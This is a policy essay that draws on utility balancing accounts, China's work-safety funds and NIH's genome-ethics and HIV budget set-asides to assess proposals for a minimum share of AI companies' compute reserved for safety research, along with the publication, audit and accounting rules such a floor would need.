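PG&E spent almost exactly the approved amount on keeping trees away from power lines, which is central to preventing wildfires. A one-way account should produce this pattern. The commission approved $190 million for 2014, and PG&E spent $189.7 million. In 2015, the commission approved $194.2 million, and PG&E spent $194.1 million. No other category of operating expenses for PG&E's local power lines came within 1% of the approved amount in both years.

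We can learn little about the condition of the trees from such a close match. Like the insurers' floor, a one-way account removes the reward for doing the same work more cheaply, so a utility might use up the money on less useful trimming. A two-way account also weakens the utility's reason to control costs above the approved amount, but it lets the company do more work in an unusually dry summer without hurting its shareholders.

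Balancing accounts also need accurate records. In an audit, the California Public Utilities Commission (2024) found that PG&E had reported inaccurate information about its balancing accounts, with discrepancies involving 13 of them. This does not in itself mean that PG&E misspent the money.

The accounts would be harder to use for an AI safety floor. PG&E's customers have already paid for the work, so unspent money should clearly go back to them. An AI company would meet the floor from its own budget, so a law would have to name some other recipient. India's law, for example, sends companies' unspent money to a government fund.

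### Reports on what PG&E spent

Since 2011 PG&E has also had to report twice a year on its gas pipeline safety work. According to PG&E, it was later required to explain how the amounts in these reports relate to the amounts the commission authorised. That should prevent another argument like the one between Harpster and O'Loughlin.

Whether a utility has underspent depends on which figure its spending is compared with. PG&E reported that in 2017 it budgeted about $1.5 billion for gas pipelines and storage and spent $1.2 billion. That was about a fifth less than its own budget, but PG&E said it was in line with what the commission had approved. It attributed the gap to more efficient work, cheaper pressure tests and a cancelled pipeline extension, among other things. If those explanations are right, forcing PG&E to spend the whole budget would have wasted money.

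In the 2016 report, commission staff compared approved and actual safety spending across most of PG&E's business and found some very large differences.

| Actual spending compared with approved | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| All safety-related work | −8% | +7% |
| Replacing gas distribution pipelines | −38% | −10% |
| Gas distribution mapping | −57% | −56% |
| Electric mapping and records | −89% | −80% |
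| Emergencies on local power lines (operating expenses) | +10% | +203% |

Over the two years, PG&E spent 1% less than the approved total of $8.1 billion, or 3% less after subtracting $172 million that it could recover from customers later. But much of the overspending in 2015 went on storms, fires and other emergencies that nobody had planned for, so a total close to the approved amount does not mean that PG&E did roughly what the commission expected.

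The mapping figures are more worrying. Investigators of the San Bruno explosion had found that PG&E's records described the ruptured pipe as seamless, when it had welded seams. The commission made gas distribution mapping a safety priority and approved nearly all the money PG&E asked for in 2014, but the company spent less than half of the approved amount. For electric mapping, PG&E said that new technology had lowered its costs and that it had rescheduled some projects.

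Other shortfalls seem to have come from sensible decisions. PG&E replaced fewer gas mains because it had decided to replace leaking pipes to individual buildings instead of repairing them, and it spent about $90 million more than approved in the category that covers those pipes. It also spent 22% more than approved on power line patrols and inspections in 2014, partly because drought had increased wildfire risk. A rule that tied every dollar to its original category would have made both changes harder.

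These reports help the commission when it next sets prices. If PG&E postpones a project and then asks for the money again, staff can see that customers have already paid for it. It is much less clear whether the reports have raised safety spending, because PG&E also faced a huge penalty, orders to test or replace old pipelines, and public anger, any of which could have changed its behaviour. To find out whether disclosure raised spending, an AI regulator would need spending figures from before the reporting began.

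### China's work-safety funds

China requires companies in dangerous industries to set aside money for safety, with the amount determined by formula. The Ministry of Finance and State Administration of Work Safety (2012) issued rules in February 2012, and the Ministry of Finance and Ministry of Emergency Management (2022) replaced them in November 2022. The current rules cover mining, construction, oil and gas, hazardous goods, transport, fireworks, metals, machinery, weapons and electricity.

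The rates for builders below come from a model safety spending plan for construction companies, posted on the city of Linyi's website. The others come from *Measures for the Financial Management of Work Safety Expenses* (2023), the internal policy of a listed lithium salt producer that must follow the national standards.

| Activity | Base | Amount to set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Metal mines | Ore mined that month | 15 yuan a tonne underground, 5 in open pits |
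| Other non-coal mines | Ore mined that month | 8 yuan a tonne underground, 3 in open pits |
| Building mines | Construction cost | 3.5% |
| Buildings, railways and urban rail | Construction cost | 3% |
| Water and power projects | Construction cost | 2.5% |
| Smelting, chemical, oil, telecoms and equipment projects | Construction cost | 2% |
| Roads, ports and municipal works | Construction cost | 1.5% |
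| Hazardous goods | Previous year's revenue | 4.5% of the first 10 million yuan, 2.25% of the next 90 million, 0.55% of the next 900 million, 0.2% of the rest |

An underground metal mine has to set aside three times as much per tonne for safety as an open pit, presumably because the work is more dangerous. Because the amount is set per tonne, it doesn't fall with the price of metal, as a share of revenue would. Required safety spending for AI could similarly rise with the abilities of a company's models, although regulators would find those much harder to measure than tonnes of ore.

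The scale for hazardous goods would be a poor model for AI because the largest developers, which probably create the most danger, would face the lowest rate. A producer with revenue of 10 million yuan has to set aside 4.5% of it (450,000 yuan), while one with revenue of 2 billion yuan has to set aside less than 0.5% (about 9.4 million yuan). A falling rate may make sense for chemicals if a small plant needs much the same alarms and training as a large one.

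Linyi's plan lists rescue equipment and drills, safety inspections and advice, and training as safety spending for a construction company's head office. It excludes the safety assessments of new, rebuilt or expanded projects. This exclusion looks like a rule against substitution, since a builder would probably have to pay for those assessments anyway. But the list also includes other spending "directly related" to work safety, which gives companies some room for relabelling.

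The rules, *Measures for the Extraction and Use of Enterprise Work Safety Expenses*, define the money as an amount that a company sets aside, charges to its costs and uses only for safety. If a mine sets aside 15 million yuan in a year but spends only 6 million, its costs still rise by the full 15 million, so postponing the other 9 million of safety work doesn't increase its profit. PG&E's shareholders, by contrast, gained from each dollar it didn't spend on maintenance. The mine's managers may still want to delay the work to keep the cash.

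A company could use a reserve of this kind to smooth its profits by setting aside more than required in a good year and less in a bad one. The formula limits this because a mine must set aside at least the amount its tonnage requires, but a company that goes above the minimum has more freedom to vary the amount.

Competition for construction contracts could undermine the rule, because a builder can win with a low bid and then cut safety spending. The transport ministry's draft rules for road and waterway projects address this by requiring the client to list the safety money separately, at a fixed price that bidders can't change. The client calculates that price from the maximum bid it will accept, so a low bid doesn't reduce the safety money.

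Chinese inspectors mainly check whether companies set aside and used the money as required. A 2023 inspection form for builders records how much companies should have set aside, how much they did set aside, and how much they used properly or improperly. It also records how many companies had to correct their practices, but not accidents or what the money bought.

Accident figures alone would not show whether the funds work. The rules cover whole industries, which leaves few similar companies outside them for comparison. Required spending rates are also higher for more dangerous work, so companies with large funds might have more accidents even if the funds prevented some. A better test would compare activities whose required rates rose in 2022 with those whose rates stayed the same.

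### Measuring the work and the results

According to Harpster's figures, PG&E spent $86.9 million on operating and maintaining its pipelines and storage in 2009, almost exactly the approved $87.1 million. A regulator who checked only that total would have missed that managers had set the budget for checking the condition of pipelines 32% below the gas division's request, and that unplanned repairs were using up money intended for other maintenance.

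PG&E changed how it inspected its pipes to save money. Its most thorough method sends an instrument through the pipe. PG&E inspected an average of 125 miles a year this way from 2005 to 2008, but only 26 miles a year in 2009 and 2010. It relied more on a cheaper method that looks for external corrosion and can't detect flaws in welded seams.

Counting the miles inspected would not have revealed much either. Internal inspections made up 54% of the miles PG&E assessed in the earlier period and 13% in the later one, which implies totals of roughly 230 and 200 miles a year. The total fell by about 14%, while the miles inspected internally, the better method, fell by almost 80%. An AI company could similarly run as many safety tests as before but choose ones that can't detect the most dangerous behaviour.

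The public cares about accidents, but serious ones are too rare to guide a regulator from year to year. The pipeline section that PG&E built at San Bruno in 1956 had defects that made it unsafe from the start, but it operated for 54 years before it exploded. Counts of more frequent problems, such as leaks, can also mislead. PG&E's reported leaks increased sharply in 2009 and 2010 because the company had discovered serious faults in its leak surveys and was searching more carefully. A company that looks harder for problems will seem less safe for a while, and so would an AI lab that improved its tests.

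Unfinished work was an earlier warning sign. PG&E repaired most or all of the leaks reported on its main pipelines from 2001 to 2006, but from 2007 to 2010 it repaired half or fewer in every year except 2008. Between 2004 and 2010, the time repair requests spent in the backlog rose by a third, even though PG&E issued 46% fewer repair orders.

California has since begun to link safety spending to results. Besides filing annual spending reports, utilities must now compare the expected costs and benefits of their safety programmes with the actual ones. Energy Central reported in December 2025 that the benefits of projects to bury power lines must at least equal their costs. A draft rule would also let utilities recover the money only if the work met performance standards and did better than the alternatives, with an annual audit.

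For an AI company, a comparable measure would be the number of serious flaws its testers have found but its engineers have not fixed, and how long each has been waiting. The company could keep that number low by testing less, so a regulator would also have to check how much it tests and what its tests can find.

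## Reserved shares in genome and HIV research

A small research field that gets more money may have to train people before it can use it, while a utility can hire contractors who already know how to inspect pipelines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, has reserved fixed budget shares for two fields. Research on the ethics of genetics gets 5% of one institute's grant budget, and HIV/AIDS research got about 10% of the whole NIH budget until 2015.

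### The genome project's ethics reserve

The Human Genome Project mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. Many people feared that insurers and employers would use the results to discriminate against anyone with a genetic risk of disease. In October 1988 James Watson, the project's first director at NIH, announced at a press conference that part of its budget would pay for research on such problems. The resulting programme was known as ELSI, for "ethical, legal and social implications". Juengst, its first head, writes in *Self-Critical Federal Science?* (1996) that Watson made the decision alone, in answer to a reporter's question. The announcement surprised everyone, including the congressional subcommittee that funded NIH, and one senior NIH official asked Watson why he wanted to subsidise "self-styled 'ethicists'".

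The programme received 3% of the genome budget in 1990, 4.7% in 1991 and an average of 5.1% from 1992 to 1995, according to the *Review of the Ethical, Legal and Social Implications Research Program* from the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the part of NIH that ran the project. Its funding grew from $1.5 million to $6.3 million because its share rose and the genome budget itself grew about two and a half times. Neither 3% nor 5% seems to have come from an estimate of how much ethics research the project needed, and the same is true of the shares proposed for AI safety.

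Congress wrote the reserve into law in June 1993. The U.S. Code's *Purpose of Institute* (1993) requires the director to make "not less than 5 percent" available each year. The director can avoid the requirement for a year by certifying to two congressional committees that too few proposals met NIH's review standards.

The institute seems to treat this minimum as a target. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) reports that the share was between 5.1 and 5.4% every year from 2018 to 2021. If managers had wanted much more ethics research than the law required, the share would probably have risen further above 5%, so the minimum is probably binding. These percentages are shares of the budget for research outside the institute's own laboratories. The statute refers more broadly to money for the institute's purposes, and 5% of that would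 be a larger sum.

### What the money bought

By 2013 the programme had spent nearly $317 million on more than 480 projects, according to NHGRI (2014). Of the 126 projects and related activities it funded in roughly its first five years, 48 dealt with bringing genetic tests into medical care, 31 with privacy and fair use of genetic information, 21 with education and 14 with the conduct of genetics research. The money went to philosophers, lawyers, sociologists, psychologists and doctors, many of them young or new to NIH.

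The work on cystic fibrosis is a good example. After scientists found the gene in 1989, doctors expected a rush of people wanting tests and too few staff to explain the results. The programme paid for studies that offered testing and counselling. Far fewer people in the general population wanted the test than expected, and most of those who took it were not unduly anxious. Boyer and McEwen write in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)* that these results led to an NIH conference in 1997 and then to guidelines from two medical societies. Two other NIH institutes joined the call for these studies, so some of the work might have happened without the reserve.

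### Distance from decisions

Critics complained that the programme paid people to study the genome project without giving them any influence over it. Watson's own remarks encouraged this view. *Grand Challenges in Global Health* repeats his comment that "it kept us from being attacked". Lori Andrews, a law professor who chaired the programme's working group, reported that Watson had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done".

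Andrews was not a neutral witness, because she had resigned in 1996 after a dispute with Francis Collins, Watson's successor. Collins had vetoed a planned anthology on behavioural genetics, and Andrews accused the institute of interfering with the group's budget and public positions. The other members resigned after an outside review recommended restructuring the group. Dolan and colleagues describe the committees that followed as mostly reviewing grants and suggesting priorities.

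Researchers in the programme also could not ask whether the genome project deserved its money. Juengst accepts this limit but argues that they were otherwise quite free, because they proposed their own projects and outside experts reviewed the proposals. One geneticist told him it was the only federal science programme he had seen that funded its own critics.

Ethics researchers did eventually influence the science. In 1995, when it became clear that most of the DNA for the first reference genome would come from one person, they warned that if anyone identified the donor, the donor and their relatives could face discrimination. The project then recruited more donors and obtained proper consent from them. Boyer and McEwen call this the programme's first direct contribution to the daily work of genome researchers, about five years after the project began. In later projects, ethics researchers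 helped decide which populations to study and how to describe them.

An AI company could meet a safety floor with good research and still ignore the results when it decides whether to release a model.

### A field that might not otherwise exist

The programme's defenders reply that somebody had to create the expertise before anyone could use it. Dolan and colleagues write that, apart from some narrow studies, there had been "virtually no literature" on how to think about the social effects of a new technology. Applications rose from just over 20 in the first year to an average of 75 a year afterwards. Canada, the Netherlands, Norway and others set up their own programmes. Bioethics Today's *Nanoethics* credits the grants with building strong university bioethics programmes in the 1990s.

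Much of this praise comes from people with a stake in the programme. Dolan works at a centre funded by the programme, and Boyer and McEwen helped run the programme itself. The rise in applications also doesn't show what the applicants would have done otherwise. When someone asked the geneticist Eric Lander whether the genome project would distort molecular biology, he answered that it was "much more likely to distort research in bioethics". A philosopher who moves from studying access to health care to studying genetic privacy adds to the new field but leaves fewer people working on the old one. The reserve almost certainly increased research on the ethics of genetics, but its effect on bioethics as a whole is much less clear.

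No strong comparison group shows whether these reserved shares added real effort. Other countries in the genome project also set up ethics programmes, so they are a poor guide to what would have happened without one. The HIV share covered all of NIH, which leaves no part of the agency to compare against.

### A tenth of the NIH budget for HIV

In the early 1990s Congress and NIH informally agreed that HIV/AIDS research would receive about 10% of the agency's budget. AIDS had become the leading cause of death among Americans aged 25 to 44. *What does a disease deserve?* (Kaiser, 2015) explains that the agreement set a maximum as well as a minimum. It mostly protected existing spending, since the share was already 9.7% around 1990, according to National Academies figures.

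NIH's budget doubled between 1997 and 2003, according to The Advocate (2005), and the HIV budget grew with it. The Scientist's *Sustaining the Investment in AIDS Research* reports that Congress provided $1.8 billion for HIV research in 1999, and by 2015 the figure was about $3 billion. Meanwhile, new drugs helped cut American deaths from HIV from 45,000 in 1995 to 7,000 in 2013. One congressman complained that NIH was spending 100 times as much per HIV death as per death from heart disease.

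In December 2015 NIH stopped reserving the 10%. Collins, by then the director of NIH, said the argument for it was "not a defensible one", according to Science's *NIH drops special 10% set-aside for AIDS research*.

### What NIH's review found

Collins had ordered a review of the HIV grants the year before. A pilot analysis found that 15% of the grants did not mention HIV or AIDS in the title or abstract. Staff then examined projects due for renewal in 2016 and classed 242 of 832 outside grants, or 29%, as low priority, though Science reported the share as about 20%. These grants received $65 million, or 16% of the money, so their average size was less than half that of the others. Staff also classed 26 of 56 projects in NIH's own laboratories as low priority.

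In *Update on the Office of AIDS Research*, Eisinger (2015) says the ratings measured only a project's claim on HIV money, so a low-priority project could still be good science. The low-priority group included basic research on malaria or herpes viruses that did not involve HIV infection, and studies of drug use that mentioned HIV as one of many possible outcomes. Some researchers did not know that their grants came from HIV money, so NIH officials must have applied the label, probably because each institute had to spend its HIV allocation every year. Unlike the Chinese firms' relabelling, this relabelling did not require anyone to misreport a cost.

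NIH moved the $65 million into a common pool for more relevant HIV projects. That was only about 2% of the HIV budget, but Science estimated that the total could pass $400 million, or about 13%, if reviews in later years found the same proportion. None of this money left HIV research, because a 1993 law still required a separate HIV budget. The researchers who lost it could apply for other NIH money, but might face stiffer competition for it.

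The agency also decided how to count projects that were only partly about HIV:

| Part of the project that concerns HIV | Part that HIV money can pay for |
|---|---|
| Less than 10% | 0% |
| 10–25% | 25% |
| 26–50% | 50% |
| 51–75% | 75% |
| 76–100% | 100% |

This is more precise than the EU's three climate coefficients, but it rounds up except at the very bottom of the range. If projects were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, their average HIV content would be 50% but the average amount counted would be 60%, so HIV spending would look a fifth larger than it was. Someone planning a project that is 25% about HIV could double its HIV funding by raising that figure to 26%.

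### The case for keeping the share

Supporters of the 10% pointed out that American deaths were a poor measure of need. Collins himself noted in *Statement on NIH Efforts to Focus Research to End the AIDS Pandemic* (2015) that two million people a year were still becoming infected worldwide. Some scientists thought they were getting closer to a vaccine. HIV research had also helped patients with other diseases, for example by producing drugs for hepatitis B. If NIH allocated its money according to current American deaths, it would spend almost nothing on a virus like Ebola until an outbreak had begun.

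The Treatment Action Group (2015), which campaigns for HIV research, argued that the HIV budget had grown because NIH had grown, and that no money had come from Alzheimer's disease. This is true only in a narrow sense, because under the agreement $100 million of every extra $1 billion went to HIV before anyone compared it with Alzheimer's or anything else. NIH's budget rose by 6.6% to $32.2 billion in 2016, according to NIAID (2016), the agency's infectious disease institute. The old formula would have sent about $200 million of that increase to HIV.

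A stronger argument is that a fixed share protects long projects from changes in political fashion. NIH ranked vaccines among its top HIV priorities in 2015, but in 2025, INDY Week reports, it told Duke University's HIV vaccine consortium that it would not invite applications for the next round of funding. However, the 10% share might not have saved the consortium, because NIH could have spent the money on getting existing HIV drugs to more people.

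### When money arrives faster than people

In 2012, NIH's heart, lung and blood institute funded 42% of its HIV proposals but only 18% of the others. A senator cited these figures as evidence that HIV research received too much money. If the two groups were equally good and the institute always chose the best from each, more than half of the funded HIV proposals (24 of every 42) would have been rejected at the 18% rate. The HIV proposals may have been better than average, but the gap is large.

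The genome ethics programme funded only 20 to 25% of its applications in the early years, so it had enough applicants but still lacked some kinds of expertise. The 1993 law specifically mentioned gene patents, but Boyer and McEwen say the programme had a major influence on patent policy only after 2004, when it began funding larger research centres and found a team that understood the science, law and economics.

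Claiborne Johnston, a stroke researcher who has studied how NIH divides its money, thinks it is circular to deny a field funding because it lacks promising projects, since funding produces them. Thomas Insel, a former head of NIH's mental health institute, partly agrees. After the institute increased spending on autism, he told Kaiser, "we saw better proposals". They are probably right over five or ten years, but a fixed share can make a field's funding grow over a much shorter period.

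In a hypothetical example, a research budget starts at 100 units, with 5% reserved for one field. The budget triples in two years and then stays level. The field can use 5 units well at the start and can expand by 25% a year as it trains people.

| Year | Main budget | 5% reserve | What the field can use well | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 173 | 8.7 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
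| 2 | 300 | 15.0 | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 300 | 15.0 | 9.8 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 300 | 15.0 | 12.2 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 300 | 15.0 | 15.3 | 0 |

In year 2 almost half of the reserve has no good project to pay for, although the percentage has not changed. Over the period the excess is 17.6 units, about a quarter of the reserve. Officials who must spend the full reserve every year will fund weak proposals or stretch the definition, as they did with HIV. Phasing in the percentage, as the genome project did, would not solve this, because a reserve that rose from 3% to 5% over the same two years would start at 3 units but still reach 15 in year 2.

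Letting the field save the excess would work better. At the same rate of growth, the field could spend all the savings by year 8. Some of the money would have to wait four or five years, longer than the three years India gives companies to finish ongoing social projects. The waiver in the genome law is cruder because it cancels the minimum for a year without saving the money for later. An AI company should not be able to grant itself such a waiver.

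A fall in the main budget creates the opposite problem. If the budget dropped back to 100 after year 5, the reserve would fall to 5 units just as the field had become able to use 15, and many of the people the field had trained would have to leave.

### When the need changes

HIV funding followed the size of the NIH budget, which had little to do with the epidemic. The share did not fall when treatment improved, and it would not have risen if the virus had become more dangerous. Under the genome law, spending on ethics similarly depends on how much the institute spends on research. But ethical problems may grow fastest when sequencing becomes cheap and millions of people can get tested, possibly while the institute's budget is flat.

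A safety floor based on compute would require more effort whenever an AI company bought more chips, even if only to serve more customers, but not when the company found a way to build much more dangerous models with the chips it already had. A legislature could require a fresh decision on the percentage every few years. NIH kept its 10% for more than two decades. When Collins finally ordered a review, the main evidence about loosely related grants came from reading their titles, abstracts and aims, which staff could have done at any time.

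## A floor on safety compute at AI companies

Under a floor on safety compute, someone would have to judge which projects are really about safety, just as NIH staff had to judge which projects were really about HIV. To get around this, the AI Futures Project proposed in August 2026 that a company be required to publish the results of whatever it ran on its safety compute, along with nearly all the code. The group expects companies to stop passing off capability research as safety research if their rivals can read it. No government has tried such a rule, and the best public figure for what a company now spends on safety covers one week at Anthropic.

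### The proposed split

Each leading American developer would have to use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving up to 5% for capability research. The customer minimum lets companies keep earning money while they train fewer new models. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customers' data, so that the compute used to serve customers didn't feed back into research. The AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits would be worthwhile once AI can do all of a company's software engineering. Its staff's median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030.

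The safety floor would start at around 5%, which the group considers tolerable even if companies effectively spent all of it on capability research. Regulators would adjust the publication rules until the compute produced useful safety results without much capability progress, and then raise the floor to about 25%. The group also wants the government and companies to try a floor of 5 to 20% soon, because nobody has worked out the details of publication.

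A 5% floor may add very little safety work by itself, since some companies are probably near that level already. It would be useful for testing the procedure. If the trial lasted for years, companies above 5% might reduce their share towards it, as Indian companies spending more than 2% did under that country's 2% rule.

### Why publication might work

Companies would publish the results of every job they ran on safety compute. They would also publish the code, except for types that the regulator had exempted in advance, such as code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask outside auditors for permission to withhold more. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure that any capability progress became public. Inspectors would then mainly check whether the company had published the work, which is much easier than judging whether the work was about safety.

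The AI Futures Project argues that a company doing capability research under this rule would pay the full cost of the compute and share the benefits with all its competitors. The argument is right about the benefits but weaker about the cost. A company under a binding floor has to use 25% of its compute this way whatever it studies, so it pays the same for the compute whether it runs safety experiments or disguised capability research. Its choice therefore depends on which of the two is worth more to it after publication.

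Suppose a faster training method would be worth 10 to a lab if it stayed secret. Of this, 7 would come from taking customers from rivals and 3 from better models that attract new customers to the whole industry. If the lab publishes the method, it loses the 7 but keeps the 3. If a safety experiment is worth only 1 to the lab, it still prefers the training method. Its rivals face the same choice, so the industry could end up sharing a lot of capability research, which Chinese companies could read too.

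Publishing the code should substantially reduce relabelling, though not entirely remove the incentive for it, because anyone could see if a supposed safety project wasn't one, and labs would want to avoid that embarrassment. Publication wouldn't reduce substitution, since a lab can publish safety research that it was going to do anyway.

### What publication would cost

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its rule could make safety research less relevant. Suppose a lab wants to know whether its new training method makes models more deceptive. The method is a valuable secret, so the lab tests an older one and publishes those results, which may not apply to the models it is about to release. An exemption for the new method would solve this, but every exemption lets labs keep some research secret, which restores part of their incentive to label capability research as safety research.

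A recent assessment suggests that companies would ask for many exemptions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the published account. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative. Anthropic told them it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

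Evidence about the speed of AI research is probably more sensitive than most safety work, so the comparison may exaggerate the problem. But the harm Anthropic wanted to avoid is the same one the AI Futures Project relies on to deter cheating. A company that finds this harm unacceptable will fight for exemptions or keep its best methods out of its safety experiments.

Companies could hardly publish some kinds of safety work. A misuse monitor's output includes customers' private conversations, and publishing its code could help people evade the monitor. If only published work counted, a company would have to run its monitors on the compute left over after both minimums, and it might cut back on monitoring.

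### Auditors and definitions

The AI Futures Project considers an alternative in which companies keep their safety research private. Outside auditors would check that the compute went to safety and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its best models. Regulators would adjust the floor according to that estimate. Researchers could work on the newest models with the company's real code, but somebody would again have to define safety research.

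Westover and Sheffield (2026) make the most careful public attempt at a definition in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*. They want to limit the compute that companies spend on capabilities, so they try to define capabilities work rather than safety work. They would count doubtful cases as capability research, because wrongly exempting work that speeds up AI does more harm than wrongly restricting work that doesn't. They reject the simplest definition, which would cover everything an AI company does, partly because companies need some compute outside the limit to improve safety.

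This approach suits a cap better than a floor. A project that makes a model both safer and more useful uses up part of the company's capability allowance under a cap, but the company can still do it. Under a floor, the project earns no credit, so a company short of its target has a reason to replace it with a less useful project that is purely about safety.

Work that isn't capability research isn't necessarily safety research either. Westover and Sheffield also exempt some narrow product development from their definition of capability research. If a legislature borrowed that definition and required 25% of compute to go to non-capability work, a company could meet part of the requirement by building product features.

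### Giving compute away

A company could also meet the AI Futures Project's floor by donating compute to outside safety non-profits. The recipients would choose the research, so the company could not pass off its own projects as safety research. Donations could also serve the same purpose as utilities' balancing accounts if the company gave outsiders any safety compute left unused at the end of the quarter.

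Non-profits would find it hard to absorb this much donated compute. A quarter of OpenAI's 2025 capacity would be nearly 0.5 GW, more than twice what the whole company had in 2023. Non-profits would also need money for researchers' salaries, which a gift of chips doesn't cover, and many important experiments require access to models that companies have not released. Donations could probably meet a useful part of a 5% floor, but they seem unlikely to meet most of a 25% floor in the next several years.

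### Limiting risk or capability directly

The AI Futures Project would eventually prefer a risk limit, with the government capping the weighted average of several outside assessors' estimates of the chance of catastrophe. In the group's example, the cap is about 1% a month for each of three companies, which adds up to a total risk of about 40% over a year and a half. The group compares this with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It proposes such a high limit because, in the same example, it puts the risk of full-speed development at 75%.

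A risk limit could slow companies down when it mattered most. According to the group, a constant compute share delays progress mainly while models are still fairly weak, but extra time would be more valuable later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help with safety research. However, a government could use a vague risk estimate to punish a company it disliked. The group also doubts that a limit on near-term risk would encourage enough long-term alignment research, which is a reason to keep a safety floor even with a risk limit.

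In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed another substitute: common limits based on measurements such as *pretraining loss*, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the loss curve for Anthropic's models, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For example, it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.

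A limit of this kind would give a company a stronger reason to do good safety research than a floor would, because a failed project counts toward a floor as much as a successful one. If a company can't build a more capable model until its monitoring improves, it needs its monitoring research to succeed. However, companies that set their own milestones might choose easy ones.

### Who could impose a floor

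The AI Futures Project wrote in a post that the US government could already require companies to slow down, with almost no preparation. A commenter replied that no existing statute gives anyone this power. The government might try the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that this law does not authorise peacetime tariffs, and the commenter expected similar scepticism about using it for AI. The Defense Production Act lets the government direct industrial production, but Congress designed it to increase factory output, and a court might not accept its use to reduce the output of data centres.

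Even with a suitable statute, an agency normally needs 12 to 24 months to publish a draft rule, answer comments and issue the final version, and a judge could then block it. The reader's estimate of four to six years for the whole process, including a new law, seems too pessimistic if a disaster prompts the law. By the reader's account, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act about eight months after Enron collapsed and the Dodd-Frank Act about 15 months after the financial crisis. Adding two years for the rule brings the total to roughly three years. Congress could save more time by writing the percentage and the main definitions into the statute.

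Other readers answered that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, and that the executive branch has already put pressure on AI companies without clear legal authority. Such measures may be enough for a short pause, but a floor on safety compute would have to last for years and survive lawsuits, so the objection is mostly right. The AI Futures Project accepts that some of its proposals may need Congress to act, and suggests that an agreement between companies or enforcement by states might be enough for others. The proposed federal ban on state rules for AI development could prevent that state enforcement.

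Auditors would also need a legal right of access, like the one bank examiners have to a bank's records. Another reader pointed out that METR has access to Anthropic's systems only because Anthropic allows it, and that a company could withdraw access as soon as an audit threatened to restrict its training.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) is more cautious about compulsion. It would use incentives instead, and only after automated research had crossed a threshold of severe risk. It leaves open whether the government should influence how companies allocate compute and staff. For now, it favours policies that have few downsides, or bring other benefits, if the dangers never appear. A 25% floor does badly by that standard because companies would give up a lot of compute whether or not the dangers were real, while a 5% trial does much better because they would give up less.

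An incentive could be a subsidy, which works like a matching grant. Suppose the government pays a quarter of the cost of safety compute, and a company responds by raising its safety compute from 8 units to 12. The government pays for 3 units and gets 4 new ones, although two-thirds of its money goes to work the company would have done anyway. The subsidy still needs a definition of safety compute, and it rewards relabelling at every level of spending, whereas a floor rewards it only until the company reaches the required share.

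### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, gives figures on how the company uses its compute. About 6% of the compute it used for AI R&D between 13 and 20 July went to safety research, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic called this estimate conservative because it excluded research that helped both safety and capability, as well as the classifiers that screen for misuse.

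The company also warned that the share does not reflect its whole safety effort, because safety research usually needs much less compute than training a leading model. This is a fair point, since a researcher might spend a month designing a test for deception and then run it on a few chips, which would barely change the share.

A second figure in the news coverage, 12%, is less reliable because two articles explain it differently. IT之家 reports that safety's share rises to about 12% when only AI-driven research is counted, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research made up 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute. Both articles give the 6% figure.

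That 6% covers only eight days and relies on Anthropic's own definitions. The company described the measurements as prototypes and plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. It also discussed reserving compute for safety as one possible use of such figures. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. This is convincing for total compute, since inspectors can count chips and check purchases, but less so for the safety share, because the same chips can run safety experiments and train products.

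Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for a planned sale of shares, supports this doubt by describing the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool". As Gan notes, the filing also states that demand for compute has historically exceeded what the company had available. There are therefore no separate safety chips for an inspector to visit, and other teams want every chip that safety researchers use. The pool's flexibility has limits, since the filing warns that leased or dedicated equipment might be poorly suited to the company's future needs.

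### Keeping accounts of compute

A regulator would need much better records than one company's estimate for one week. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly any rule for slowing AI development depends on regular, audited reports of how companies use their compute. Without such reports, a company could break the rule on compute that auditors don't see.

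Larsen and Dean describe how such reports could work. A company would log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, on which type of chip, and for how long. It would convert the hours into a common unit based on what each chip can do, so an hour on an old, slow chip would count for less. People and AI systems would then sort the jobs into four categories: serving customers, safeguard classifiers, capability R&D, and other R&D. Idle chips would be listed separately.

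The company might publish the totals every two weeks, with an explanation of its methods and an estimate of the error. It would also describe perhaps 30 of its non-capability projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. This sample could be surprisingly effective. If a share *p* of the compute in that category belonged somewhere else, the chance that at least one of the misplaced projects would appear in the sample is

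$$1-(1-p)^{30}.$$

When *p* is 10%, the chance is 96%. When it is 5%, the chance is 79%, and the company would face the same test again two weeks later. Readers would have to recognise a misplaced project from its description, so the test would fail if the descriptions were short or vague. NIH found its loosely related HIV grants in much the same way, but only after two decades.

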